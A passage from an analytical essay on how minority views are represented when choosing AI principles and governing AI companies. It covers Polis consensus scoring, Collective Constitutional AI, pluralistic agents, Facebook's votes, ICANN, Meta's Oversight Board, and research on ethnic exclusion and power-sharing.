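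| A | 85 | 1 | 86% | 0.16 |
| B | 60 | 7 | 67% | 0.44 |
| C | 45 | 10 | 55% | 0.46 |
| D | 72 | 10 | 82% | 0.73 |

Statement A has the most support overall but the lowest score, because multiplying the large group's 86/92 by the small group's 2/12 gives only 0.16. The ten people therefore have something close to a veto, which, unlike a political veto, takes effect automatically.

The large group has the same power, however. Suppose statement C would protect the minority. All ten members of the minority agree with it, but only half of the 90 people in the large group do, so it scores 0.46. To pass the cut-off of 0.723 that one project used, a statement with unanimous support in the small group would need 72 of the 90 to agree, as they do with statement D. So the score is much better at keeping out statements the minority dislikes than at including ones the minority needs.

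### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used this score to choose principles for a language model. Their method builds on Constitutional AI, in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and trains a model to judge and revise its own answers using it. The list replaces some of the human ratings, and people can read and dispute it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened when members of the public wrote the list.

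The team recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. It could not match by race because it relied on the survey company's data. It screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, after a pilot without that filter had produced unusable answers. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and requests that a constitution couldn't meet, such as keeping up with the news.

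Polis sorted the 1,002 participants into two opinion groups. The published group sizes, 708 and 386, add up to more than the number of participants, so they are only a rough guide. Anthropic (2023) reported a high degree of consensus on most statements.

To choose the principles, the team ranked the statements by score and worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, because it wanted two documents of similar length. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which therefore didn't reflect any view about how much agreement is enough. A cut-off at the median score, 0.70, would have admitted half of the statements. After merging similar statements, the team had 75 principles in a form suitable for training, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

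The team then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

The public model had a lower bias score in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of social bias that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but rated the model trained on Anthropic's list slightly more harmless.

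On a test that compares a model's answers with American opinion polls, the public model matched every political group 2 or 3 percentage points less closely than the other model. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. Choosing principles with a representative sample therefore didn't produce a model with representative opinions. The researchers also had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so the bias results don't show which principles, if any, caused the improvement.

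### Protections missing from the public constitution

The team began the vote with 21 example statements of its own. One asked the AI to respect non-Western perspectives, one to prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and one to address historical injustices and systemic biases. None of the three appears among the 75 principles. The public constitution also has no equivalent of the four principles in Anthropic's own constitution about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds.

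Huang and colleagues don't explain these omissions, but the team worked down a ranked list, so the three statements probably scored below the cut-off. The public constitution does include other statements about particular groups. It asks the model to be accessible to disabled people, to avoid racism and sexism, and to encourage acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds. Hostile statements were also left out, including one listed by Anthropic that opposed training AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion and had little support overall.

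Most of the surviving principles require equal treatment, while two of the missing ones would have required priority or redress. A score that lets either opinion group block a statement is likely to produce this pattern, because people who would accept equal treatment may object to giving others priority. Disability is a partial exception, perhaps because participants didn't expect to lose anything by making the AI more accessible. Three statements are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a process designed to prevent a "tyranny of the majority" can leave out protections that its own organisers suggested.

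This is partly because Polis groups people by opinion rather than identity, so a Muslim participant could belong to either group. The smaller group might be the one that most disliked giving marginalised communities priority. In that case, the score would have protected its members from a rule meant to help other minorities.

A later proposal, *Living constitutions* (2026), draws on constitutional theory and citizen science. It would have the public develop an AI's principles in repeated rounds, so a statement that failed in one round could return in another. But if the participants, groups and cut-off stayed the same, a persistent minority would probably lose again.

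### Justified representation

A rule can choose a list of statements that covers the population, rather than the statements with the broadest agreement. The best-known standard of this kind is justified representation. If n people choose k statements, then for every group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, the list must include a statement that at least one member of the group approves of.

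Suppose 100 people choose ten statements. Ninety people approve of the same ten statements, and the other ten people approve only of an eleventh statement, that the model should answer in their language. If the ten statements with the most approvals win, the majority fills the whole list. Under justified representation, a group needs 100/10 = 10 people to claim a place, so the minority's statement gets one. If the list had only five places, a group would need 20 people and the minority would have no claim.

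The standard is easy to satisfy when people agree on generalities. If one of the ten also approves of "The AI should be polite", and that statement is on the list, the whole group counts as represented. With 1,002 participants and 75 principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, 14 people would be enough to qualify for representation. But most groups of 14 would include somebody who approved of a principle such as being respectful, so the standard would rarely have required anything more. Stronger versions assign each person to a single statement, with about the same number of people per statement, so that one popular generality can't count as representing everyone.

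Fish, Gölz and colleagues applied this stronger kind of standard in *Generative Social Choice* (2024). Because people can't vote on every possible statement, the researchers had a language model draft statements and predict how well each would suit each participant, based on the participant's answers to a survey about how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Of 100 people shown the resulting list of five statements, 93 felt mostly or perfectly represented. Even if the other seven had agreed with one another, they would have been too few to be entitled to a statement on the list, since a list of five requires groups of 20. The method also depends on the model's predictions, which may be less accurate for people whose views are rare in its training data.

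Adding a minority's view to a list does less for the minority if a model has to act on the list. A report can present opposing statements side by side, but a model trained on opposing principles has to choose between them. Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the model to resolve such conflicts. Even if a minority got its own principle included, the model could still follow a competing one nearly every time.

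### The proportional veto principle

When people must agree on a single option, the proportional veto principle lets each group rule out a share of the options that corresponds to its size. With m options, a group that makes up a share s of the voters can rule out fewer than s × m of them. If 100 people are choosing from 40 draft statements, a group of ten can rule out three, since 0.1 × 40 is 4 and the number must be below 4. This limit ensures that at least one draft survives, because ten groups of ten could rule out all 40 drafts if each could rule out four, but can rule out at most 30 with three each.

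The principle protects small groups only when there are many options. In the choice between X and Y, a tenth of the voters can rule out fewer than 0.2 options, which means none. Near-duplicates also weaken the protection. If ten of the 40 drafts contain the same insulting sentence, the minority can rule out only three, leaving seven.

This makes the principle well suited to language models, which can write any number of drafts, but it also gives power to whoever instructs the model. One existing system, the Habermas Machine, writes possible group statements from participants' opinions and revises the chosen one after they criticise it. Participants often preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). If such a system used a proportional veto, a tenth of the participants could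 rule out just under a tenth of what the model was likely to write. But a developer could keep a minority's main demand out of every draft by telling the model to avoid it. The minority could then rule out the worst drafts but would have no good one to choose.

### Agents that argue for people

All these methods require people to vote, write or answer questions, and few will do so for every decision. Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a substitute in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues on that person's behalf in a written discussion with other people's agents. A separate agent drafts the policy and revises it after each round.

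The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people had to agree on a policy for swarms of AI agents. General wording satisfied the simulated people so easily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers therefore switched to a task with unavoidable losers, dividing a budget among four priorities, such as personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

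An agent's influence was measured by how closely the final budget matched the one its person wanted. If she wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent for the four priorities and the group gave each 25 per cent, the differences add up to 40 points. Subtracting half of that from 100 gives a similarity of 80 out of 100.

Across 5,947 discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state exact figures. Agents that spoke later in the round also had more influence. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference. A group whose members don't know these tactics, or can't get the more persuasive model, could therefore lose influence even with its full share of agents.

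The researchers then tried the system with 746 people in the United States, chosen to match the population by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order and rated them.

| Process | What the person did | Mean satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for her | 6.9 |
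| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI wrote the budget | 6.1 |

The agents closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion on a satisfaction questionnaire, and 82 per cent on a fairness questionnaire, where agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly. On the simpler scale in the table, they closed only about half of the gap. Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, which they had not tried.

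These ratings are weak evidence about how the process treats minorities, because each discussion included only one real person and four simulated participants. The study also measured whether people liked the process, not whether those who disagreed with the rest got a better budget. Budgets are also easy to split. If 10 people want all the money to go to one priority and 90 want none to go to it, a compromise can give it a tenth, but there is no such compromise on whether to release a model.

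The format may help a minority in some ways. Every agent sends one message per round under an alias, so nobody can dominate by talking more or having higher status. But 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people might manipulate the system. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's views as a debate went on. Such drift would hurt people whose views are furthest from the model's.

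Agents could also cut off a minority's main way of gaining influence, which is changing people's minds. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after a direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent, a small but significant difference. If everyone sends an agent, members of the majority might never hear the minority's case. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than replace it.

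### Explicit principles on minority rights

Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, calls language models "majoritarian machines" because the predominant view in the training data shapes how a model handles a subject, unless the developer intervenes. He also considers the collective constitution majoritarian, because it set minority views aside. That description doesn't quite fit the selection rule, under which a majority of all participants could not pass a statement that the smaller opinion group firmly rejected. But he is right that minority views had no guaranteed place, since neither group could add a principle that the other opposed.

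Caputo's remedy comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought that political decisions should mainly respect majority opinion, but less so when serious constitutional rights are at stake. A model would need what Caputo calls meta-principles, which rank above its other principles and settle conflicts between them, and these would include protection for minority rights. Suppose the public votes for a principle that the model should avoid subjects most people find offensive, and most people find a small religion's funeral customs offensive. A member of that religion asks the model how to arrange a funeral. The ordinary principle favours refusing, but a higher principle of equal treatment for all religions would require the model to answer.

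Caputo accepts that developers don't yet know how best to build this ranking into a model. They could mark certain principles as superior and test whether the model considers them first. He also suggests asking people to judge concrete cases, since groups that disagree about principles may still agree on how to handle a particular funeral.

A ranking works only if the model detects when it applies. Bao and colleagues gave four current models 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. Only 13.7 per cent of the 364 responses handled the difficulty properly. The prompts were artificial and the test was a pilot, but the results suggest that a model may fail to detect when a minority's right should override an ordinary preference.

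How well higher principles protect minorities also depends on who writes and interprets them. If the public chooses them by majority vote, the majority decides how far to limit itself. If they need consensus across opinion groups, any one group can block them. If a company writes them, they last only as long as the company wants, unless something outside the company makes them binding. A model that interprets its own constitution is not an independent judge, so people it treats badly still need somewhere else to complain.

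### Who defines the groups

The consensus score protects only groups that the software identifies. Suppose 1,000 people take part and ten of them speak a neglected language. Polis finds two opinion groups of 500, with all ten in the second. A statement that the AI should answer only in major languages gets 475 votes in favor from the first group and 465 from the second, while all ten vote against it. The statement scores 0.88 and passes easily. If the ten formed a third group, the same votes would give it a score of 0.07.

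The ten are unlikely to form their own group. Polis finds groups by placing participants on a two-dimensional map that captures the main patterns in their votes, then looking for clusters. People who differ on only two or three of 275 statements land close together on this map. In Collective Constitutional AI, each participant also voted on only about one statement in eight, so ten people would have cast one or two votes on a typical statement. That is too few to estimate their views reliably, even if Polis had identified them as a group.

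Organisers could name the groups in advance, which would be the corporate approach to power-sharing. Clustering people by opinion is closer to the liberal approach. The named groups could include speakers of small languages, and organisers could recruit enough of them to estimate their views. But, as with reserved seats, anyone whose group was not listed would lack this protection.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90 per cent of every group supports scores about 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four. It would pass the 0.723 cut-off with three groups but fail with four, even if nobody's views changed. Dividing participants into more groups gives small groups more power to block statements, including statements that would protect other small groups.

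Mushkani describes a study of city streets that kept the groups' judgements separate. Its model produced 28 outputs, each for one group and one criterion, instead of a single average. This preserved disagreements that an average would have hidden, but the study had only 12 raters, too few to represent any of the groups. Mushkani accepts that AI systems have to simplify people's judgements, provided that developers explain their categories, keep a record of dissent and let the people affected challenge both.

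Collective Constitutional AI meets part of this standard. The team published the anonymised votes and its code, so critics can redraw the opinion groups and see which principles would change. But they can't check whether Black or Native American participants wanted different principles from everyone else, because the data don't include race.

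## How users are represented in the governance of AI companies

A rule for combining preferences can count only the people who take part, and the company that builds an AI model usually chooses them. Users would be more securely represented if they could vote on the company's policies, elect some of its directors, sit on randomly selected panels, or appeal to a separate board whose decisions bound the company. Technology organisations have tried all four, mostly outside AI.

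### Why users are hard to represent

Landemore reports in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. These users have little in common except the product. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT slightly worse for some of them, each loses too little to make organising a protest worthwhile, even if their combined loss is large. Those who care most can switch to a rival, and OpenAI then stops hearing from them.

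A company that places survey invitations in conversations at random will over-represent its heaviest users. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 users have 20 conversations a week with it and the other 900 have one each. The 100 account for 2,000 of the 2,900 conversations, so a tenth of the users would receive about 69 per cent of the invitations. Speakers of a neglected language may well be light users because the model works badly for them. Inviting a random sample of account holders would correct the imbalance but would still miss people without an account, such as a benefit claimant whose file an official enters into the model.

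| Device | Who chooses the representatives | Must the organisation obey? |
|---|---|---|
| User votes (Facebook, 2009–2012) | Nobody, since users vote directly | Only if more than 30 per cent of users vote |
| Elected directors (ICANN, 2000) | Registered users in each world region | No, but the directors vote on its board |
| Panels drawn by lot (Meta's Community Forums) | Chance, within a sample the organisers design | No |
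| Separate board (Meta's Oversight Board) | Meta at first, later mainly the board itself | Yes on individual posts, no on policy |

### Facebook's user votes

After protests over who controlled users' personal information, Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on changes to its main policies and, if enough of them commented, vote on the changes. The result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users voted. The scheme did not cover decisions about products.

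| Vote | Active users | Votes cast | Turnout | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 60 million |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 270 million |
| December 2012 | Over 1 billion | 668,872 | 0.07% | 300 million |

In the first vote, nearly three-quarters supported Facebook's new terms (Ortutay, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, 2009), so the company could adopt them without defying the voters. In June 2012, about 87 per cent voted to keep the old policies, according to Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, but Facebook adopted the new ones anyway. It did the same in December, when 88 per cent voted against the changes. Reason's *Facebook Dropping Voting as Prerequisite to Privacy Changes* (2012) notes that after this last vote, Facebook could change its policies without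 holding another.

Facebook had some reason to discount the results. The 589,141 people who opposed the December changes had chosen to vote, so their views are weak evidence of what the other billion users thought. Schrage (2012) adds in *Our Site Governance Vote* that users' written comments had led the company to clarify its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with affiliates.

But the threshold was very hard to reach. The December vote would have needed about 450 times as many voters to meet it, and the privacy group EPIC complained about both the 30 per cent rule and the one-week voting period, according to eWeek's *Facebook User Policy Vote Ends With a Whimper*. Facebook promised in 2009 to lower the threshold, according to ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout*, but it was still 30 per cent three years later.

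The scheme offered even less to a minority. If 100 million of Facebook's billion users had shared a grievance and all had voted, turnout would have been only 10 per cent and the result advisory. A binding result would have required another 200 million voters, who could have outvoted them.

### ICANN's elected directors

ICANN is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. Its founding plan gave individual users nine seats on the board. In October 2000 users filled the first five of these seats, electing one director for each world region to a board of 19.

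The regional seats worked as a minority protection. Africa's 130 voters filled one seat, the same number as the Asia-Pacific region's 17,745. The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* explains that the designers expected a single worldwide ballot to shut out candidates from Africa and Latin America. (Its author observed the election and sat on the committee that designed it.) The small African electorate also made that seat easy to capture, since 66 votes were a majority.

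ICANN had expected about 20,000 people to register, but 158,000 completed the first step, and a late surge from the Asia-Pacific region overwhelmed its server. Each applicant then needed a code that ICANN sent by post. The envelopes were addressed in Latin script, and many came back undelivered, especially from China. Only 76,183 people activated their membership, and 34,035 voted. The Carter Center recommended using other languages besides English next time.

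Organised interests did better. Heavy media coverage led to far more registrations in Germany than in other European countries. A Japanese organisation later reported that a company and government agencies had solicited votes for a Japanese candidate. According to a Carter Center statement in ICANN's archive, ICANN's own nominees won in Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, while member-nominated candidates won in Europe and North America.

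ICANN did not hold a second election. A study committee proposed electing six user directors but admitted that it had struggled to interest users in the subject (Internet News, *ALSC Chair Defends ICANN Report*). In 2002 the board instead voted 18 to 0 for a reform without elected user seats, according to Government Technology. Karl Auerbach, who had won his seat as a critic of ICANN, was absent, so the other elected directors apparently supported the reform. ICANN's *Evolution and Reform* (2002) proposed only that the organisation consider an advisory committee for users. That committee now exists, and the wider At-Large community of users fills one voting seat on the board.

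The other 14 directors could have passed the reform even if all five elected directors had opposed it. An AI company that gave users a few board seats could likewise take those seats away, unless its charter required the users' consent.

### Panels drawn by lot

Drawing names by lot avoids the low turnout of user votes and makes it harder for an organised group to take over, although the people selected can still decline. Meta, Facebook's parent company, has used this approach in the Community Forums it runs with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Landemore reports that nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries took part in the first forum, held in 2022, on harassment in virtual reality. Meta held two more in 2023 and 2024 on generative AI, each with over 1,000 participants, who discussed questions such as what chatbots should tell users about themselves and how long companies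 should keep data. Meta chose the subjects and decided what to do with the results.

Participants in a forum like this discuss an issue in small groups before giving their opinions, so a minority can persuade others, which it can't do in a survey. But a random sample contains few members of any small minority. If speakers of neglected languages are 1 per cent of users, a panel of 100 will include none of them 37 per cent of the time. A panel of 1,000 will include about ten, and if it splits into 100 discussion groups, at least 90 or so will have no such speaker. Organisers can invite extra members of small minorities, but they have to name those minorities in advance, as with reserved seats.

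### A separate board with binding power

Meta's Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in 2020, can order the company to restore or remove a post on Facebook or Instagram. Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. Users don't elect the board's members. Meta chose the first co-chairs, worked with them to select the other early members, and pays for the board through a trust.

Meta's Oversight Board can overturn the removal of a post, such as one in a language with few speakers that a moderator misread, but its advice on general policy is not binding. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful content, including some that had protected immigrants and gay and transgender people. In April the board criticised the announcement as hasty, but it could not reverse the change.

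AI companies could copy this arrangement for decisions such as suspending an account. It would work less well for a chatbot's answers than for posts, because a model writes a new answer each time and overturning one would do little for the next user. A board would need binding power over the instructions or tests that shape all the answers, and Meta kept that kind of power for itself.

### Public-interest groups and the regulator

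Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed another route, tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator that deals with the same firms year after year may grow lenient, so they would give a public-interest group a formal role alongside it. The group would receive all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same power to take the firm to court. If the group also became too friendly with the firm, rival groups could compete to replace it.

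Suppose a regulator required AI companies to report how safely their models answer in each language. An association representing speakers of neglected languages could read the reports, argue for an earlier deadline when the regulator and a company discussed fixes, and sue if the regulator let the company miss the deadline. The association would not need to mobilise millions of users, but it would need staff who could interpret the test results.

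Somebody would still have to choose the association, and might pick a wealthy consumer body over one that represents Hausa speakers. Companies would also resist sharing details of tests for biological or cyber dangers, with good reason if a leak could help an attacker. Tripartism gives a group only the powers the regulator already has, so it can't make up for a missing rule.

### What 80 participatory projects let people decide

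Many researchers and companies involve people in designing AI without giving them any formal powers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research articles describing such projects in fields including health care, education and public services.

| What happened | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped shape the user interface | 80 |
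| Participants helped shape the system's scope or purpose | 8 |
| Participants had input into the model, such as its features or objectives | 8 |
| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Community members took part throughout | 3 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the articles. They looked for projects that designed an AI system, so a project whose participants rejected AI at the start would probably not have qualified. The other figures are harder to explain this way, since teams that publish articles about participation probably take it more seriously than most.

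Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the articles' authors, who blamed deadlines, funding and management targets. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of somebody's time, but thought that was better than nothing. Another team started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to help. Projects often exclude minorities in this way without intending to.

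Participants may lose what authority they have once the system is in use. An essay on the OECD's AI website, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, argues from fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines that control usually returns to the builders after launch, even though the system keeps changing. It recommends community councils with continuing authority over data and updates, but acknowledges that travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI budget allows. It also warns that age, gender and ethnicity affect who speaks for a community.

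### Grading OpenAI's public-input exercise

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power a company or government has handed to a democratic process:

- Level 0: the company decides alone.
- Level 1: the process gives advice when the company asks for it.
- Level 2: the process produces a decision ready to carry out, and the company can change or veto it only by a procedure or criteria set in advance.
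- Level 3: the decision is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the agreed subject.
- Level 4: binding processes start automatically when a set condition arises.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 on individual posts but only level 1 on policy. The Community Forums are also at level 1. Facebook's votes looked like level 4 on paper because comments could trigger a binding vote, but the turnout rule kept them at level 1 in practice.

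OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports the results of a public exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. Researchers and AI models then studied where the two rankings differed and proposed changes to the document. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

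This is level 1. OpenAI decided when to consult, selected the prompts and wrote the proposals, which the participants never saw in final form. It gave reasons for its decisions afterwards but had not published its grounds for rejection in advance. It could reach level 2 by letting participants approve the wording and committing to a short list of grounds for rejection. Ovadya and colleagues make a similar point about Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. One of that project's principles was later used in training a released model.

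The participants agreed with the Model Spec's rankings about 80 per cent of the time on average. This average could hide a dissatisfied minority, since it would be the same if nine-tenths of them agreed 85 per cent of the time and the other tenth only 35 per cent. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that the whole crowd shared, required everyone to read English, and recruited about a third of the participants in the United States. It acknowledges these limits and published the data, so outsiders can check whether the participants included such a minority.

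A higher level would not necessarily help that minority. At level 1 the minority can still persuade the company to protect it against popular opinion. At level 3 the company would have to carry out the panel's decisions, including any that harmed the minority. Ovadya and colleagues warn against making a poorly designed process binding, and ask evaluators to check whether it is representative and includes the people most affected. But even a representative panel can outvote a persistent minority, so a binding process also needs a veto or protected rights.

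### What the AI Pluralism Index measures

The AI Pluralism Index compares AI developers by what they publish. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani (2025) scores each developer from 0 to 1 on participation, inclusion, transparency and accountability, then averages the four scores. Consultations count only if the developer shows what it did with the responses. A language counts as supported only if at least three of these four are available in it: the product's interface, help pages, policies and a way to appeal. A chatbot that answers fluently in Hausa but has neither an interface nor an appeal form in Hausa would not count as supporting the language.

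OpenAI scored highest, at 0.32, in the first results, which used evidence up to September 2025. Anthropic scored 0.20, Google DeepMind between 0.15 and 0.17, and Meta about 0.14.

These scores leave out items for which Mushkani found no evidence either way. Evidence covered about 40 per cent of the items for OpenAI and 28 per cent for Anthropic. If the missing items all scored 0, OpenAI's total would fall to about 0.13, and if they all scored 1, it would rise to about 0.73. Anthropic's would range from about 0.06 to 0.78. These estimates assume that the missing items are spread evenly across the four parts. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the index can't show that one company gives users more influence than another.

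The overall score also mixes influence with disclosure. A company with full marks for inclusion, transparency and accountability that gave outsiders no say would score 0.75, more than twice OpenAI's result. The participation score would be a better guide for a minority, although a company can earn points on it for a well-documented consultation that it was free to ignore. Mushkani recognises that firms could publish documents without changing what they do, and that relying on English-language sources biases the results.

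### Why companies keep the last word

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in public feedback, such as collective alignment, to help keep "humanity in control" of AI, but it does not commit the company to following that feedback. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with advice from outside experts and the model itself, but not from users. Anthropic had earlier used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 70 languages within a week, so it was able to consult users on a large scale.

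Landemore wants the companies to go much further. They would first consult people worldwide through their chatbots, then hold online discussions between people, and finally convene citizens' assemblies. They would break down the results by region. Landemore helped advise an earlier OpenAI programme on public input and designs citizens' assemblies, so she has a stake in the idea. She accepts that the chatbots could distort the results, because their apparent values are sometimes more secular or individualist than those of any society surveyed. A regional breakdown would still hide minorities within each region.

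Companies have reasons for not letting such a process bind them. A security fault may need fixing within hours, and explaining it to a panel could help attackers. Directors are legally responsible for what the company does and can't carry out a decision that would break the law. Specialists may also see dangers that participants can't. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, considered whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale political manipulation, a risk that people judging one answer at a time had no reason to think about. Facebook gave a different reason in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012), arguing that audits by American and Irish regulators now held it to account in ways that had not existed when the votes began.

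Critics argue that consulting users without giving them power is just publicity. Researchers called Facebook's first vote "democracy theatre" in 2009. *Beyond the Façade* (van Geuns, 2025) uses the term "participation-washing" for consultations that make a company look accountable while it keeps control, and calls for public boards that can veto AI systems or have them withdrawn. The essay names no company, and its charge is too sweeping for Facebook and OpenAI, which both changed some of their text in response to users. But each company decided which changes to make, and the easiest changes to accept are those that require little of the company, so this arrangement helps minorities least when their requests are hard to meet.

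The companies' reasons justify some exceptions better than a general right to ignore the result. Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for sharing power where a decision seriously affects people who can't easily avoid its effects. They also point out that a company can make a process binding on one subject for a fixed period. An AI company could keep control of urgent security fixes but let an outside body set its minimum standard for language testing for two years. The company would publish the legal and safety grounds on which it could refuse that standard.

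## Whether shared power makes subordinate groups cooperate

An AI company that let an outside body set its standard for language testing would give up some control, and might hope to face fewer protests and lawsuits. Peace negotiators have a similar hope when they offer a minority seats in government. Both assume that a share of power reduces a group's grievances, meaning its members' shared sense of injustice, and that people with fewer grievances resist less. Researchers have mostly tested these assumptions on civil wars, which are very different from protests against an AI company, but the research shows where the reasoning can fail.

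### Exclusion and rebellion

The best-known evidence comes from *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), for which Cederman, Wimmer and Min built a dataset of which politically relevant ethnic groups around the world had access to state power between 1946 and 2005. An earlier dataset covered mainly minorities that had already mobilised, so researchers could not properly compare excluded groups with groups in power. It also made little distinction between being a minority and being excluded, which is wrong for countries where a minority rules.

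Groups excluded from power were more likely to come into conflict with the government, especially if they had recently lost power. Conflict was also more likely if a group had a greater capacity to mobilise or had fought before. A group therefore needed the means to organise as well as a grievance. The effect of recent loss suggests that people react more strongly to losing a position than to never having had one. If AI users are similar, a company that dropped Hausa would face stronger objections from Hausa speakers than from speakers of a language it had never supported.

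The dataset records who held power but doesn't measure how people felt about it. A strong link between exclusion and war could appear because exclusion causes grievances that lead to rebellion, or because governments exclude groups that are already dangerous.

### Which came first

Suppose 100 ethnic groups share power in a country and ten of them are preparing to rebel. The president finds out about eight of the ten and expels them from the government, along with 12 peaceful groups. All ten then rebel, as they would have done anyway. Eight of the 20 excluded groups have rebelled (40 per cent), compared with two of the 80 included ones (2.5 per cent), although exclusion caused none of the rebellions. If the president had instead placated the most dangerous groups with cabinet posts, the same comparison would understate the harm that exclusion does.

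*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) examines the order of events in 15 cases. In each, rebels from an excluded ethnic group fought in a major civil war that began after the Cold War. If the grievance theory is right, group members should have protested their exclusion before the war, and the government should have failed to meet their demands.

Nine cases fit this pattern. In six of them the government made no real concessions and attacked the group indiscriminately. In Nepal, for example, the police began an operation against left-wing radicals in mainly Indigenous districts in November 1995. Random arrests, torture and killings turned much of the local population against the government, and many people joined the Maoist rebels, who launched their war in 1996. People who would otherwise have stayed out of the fighting joined for protection or revenge.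 Governments tended to attack indiscriminately when their police were too weak or badly informed to find the actual rebels, or when they relied on militias they could not control.

In the other three cases, Georgia, Russia and Bosnia, the government alternated between concessions and refusal. Georgia declared the Abkhazians' proclamation of independence invalid, but also agreed to give them most of the seats in their regional parliament, although they were less than a fifth of the region's population. Georgian nationalists competed to take the hardest line, the agreement collapsed, and war followed in August 1992. The concessions had made it easier for the Abkhazians to organise but had not satisfied their demands. All three wars began as communist states were breaking up, so the inconsistency may have been as much a symptom of a collapsing government as a cause of war.

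In the remaining six cases, fighting came before exclusion, so exclusion may have prolonged the wars but did not start them. The Sunni insurgency in Iraq began in mid-2003, after the American-led invasion, but Sunni Arabs were not excluded from power until late 2004, when their main party left the cabinet over an attack on Falluja. Rwanda's Hutu lost power in 1994 because they lost a war, and their army regrouped across the border and went on fighting. Three of the six are from Afghanistan, where armed groups drove one another out of the capital.

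The findings weaken the original claim but don't overturn it. When the researchers removed the ambiguous cases from the worldwide statistics, excluded groups were still significantly more likely to rebel, though by a slightly smaller margin. Because all 15 groups had gone to war, the study can't show how many excluded groups stayed peaceful, or how often a timely concession prevented a war.

### Conflict among groups that share power

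Bringing a group into government doesn't end its rivalry with the groups already there. Cederman and colleagues cite their 2009 companion study, which found three kinds of state especially prone to ethnic conflict, including states where many ethnic elites share power. Each elite may fear that the others will seize control, or hope to seize it first.

In *Power-sharing*, Bormann, Cederman and colleagues distinguished this kind of war from rebellions by excluded groups. They also distinguished power-sharing rules from leaders' behaviour, because rules may not change what leaders do, and leaders may share power as intended but fight anyway. Angola's 1991 peace agreement, for example, never produced a working government of both sides, while Lebanon's leaders did share power before fighting in 1975. Peace agreements often go unfulfilled. In one set that Bormann and colleagues cite, the parties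 carried out about 75 per cent of the political provisions but only 55 per cent of the territorial ones and 34.5 per cent of the military ones.

The researchers combined data on formal rules with data on which ethnic groups actually held government posts. Where the rules required inclusion, governments included a larger share of the country's ethnic groups. Wider inclusion made rebellions by excluded groups less likely but wars between partners in government more likely. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so inclusion did not significantly reduce ethnic war overall.

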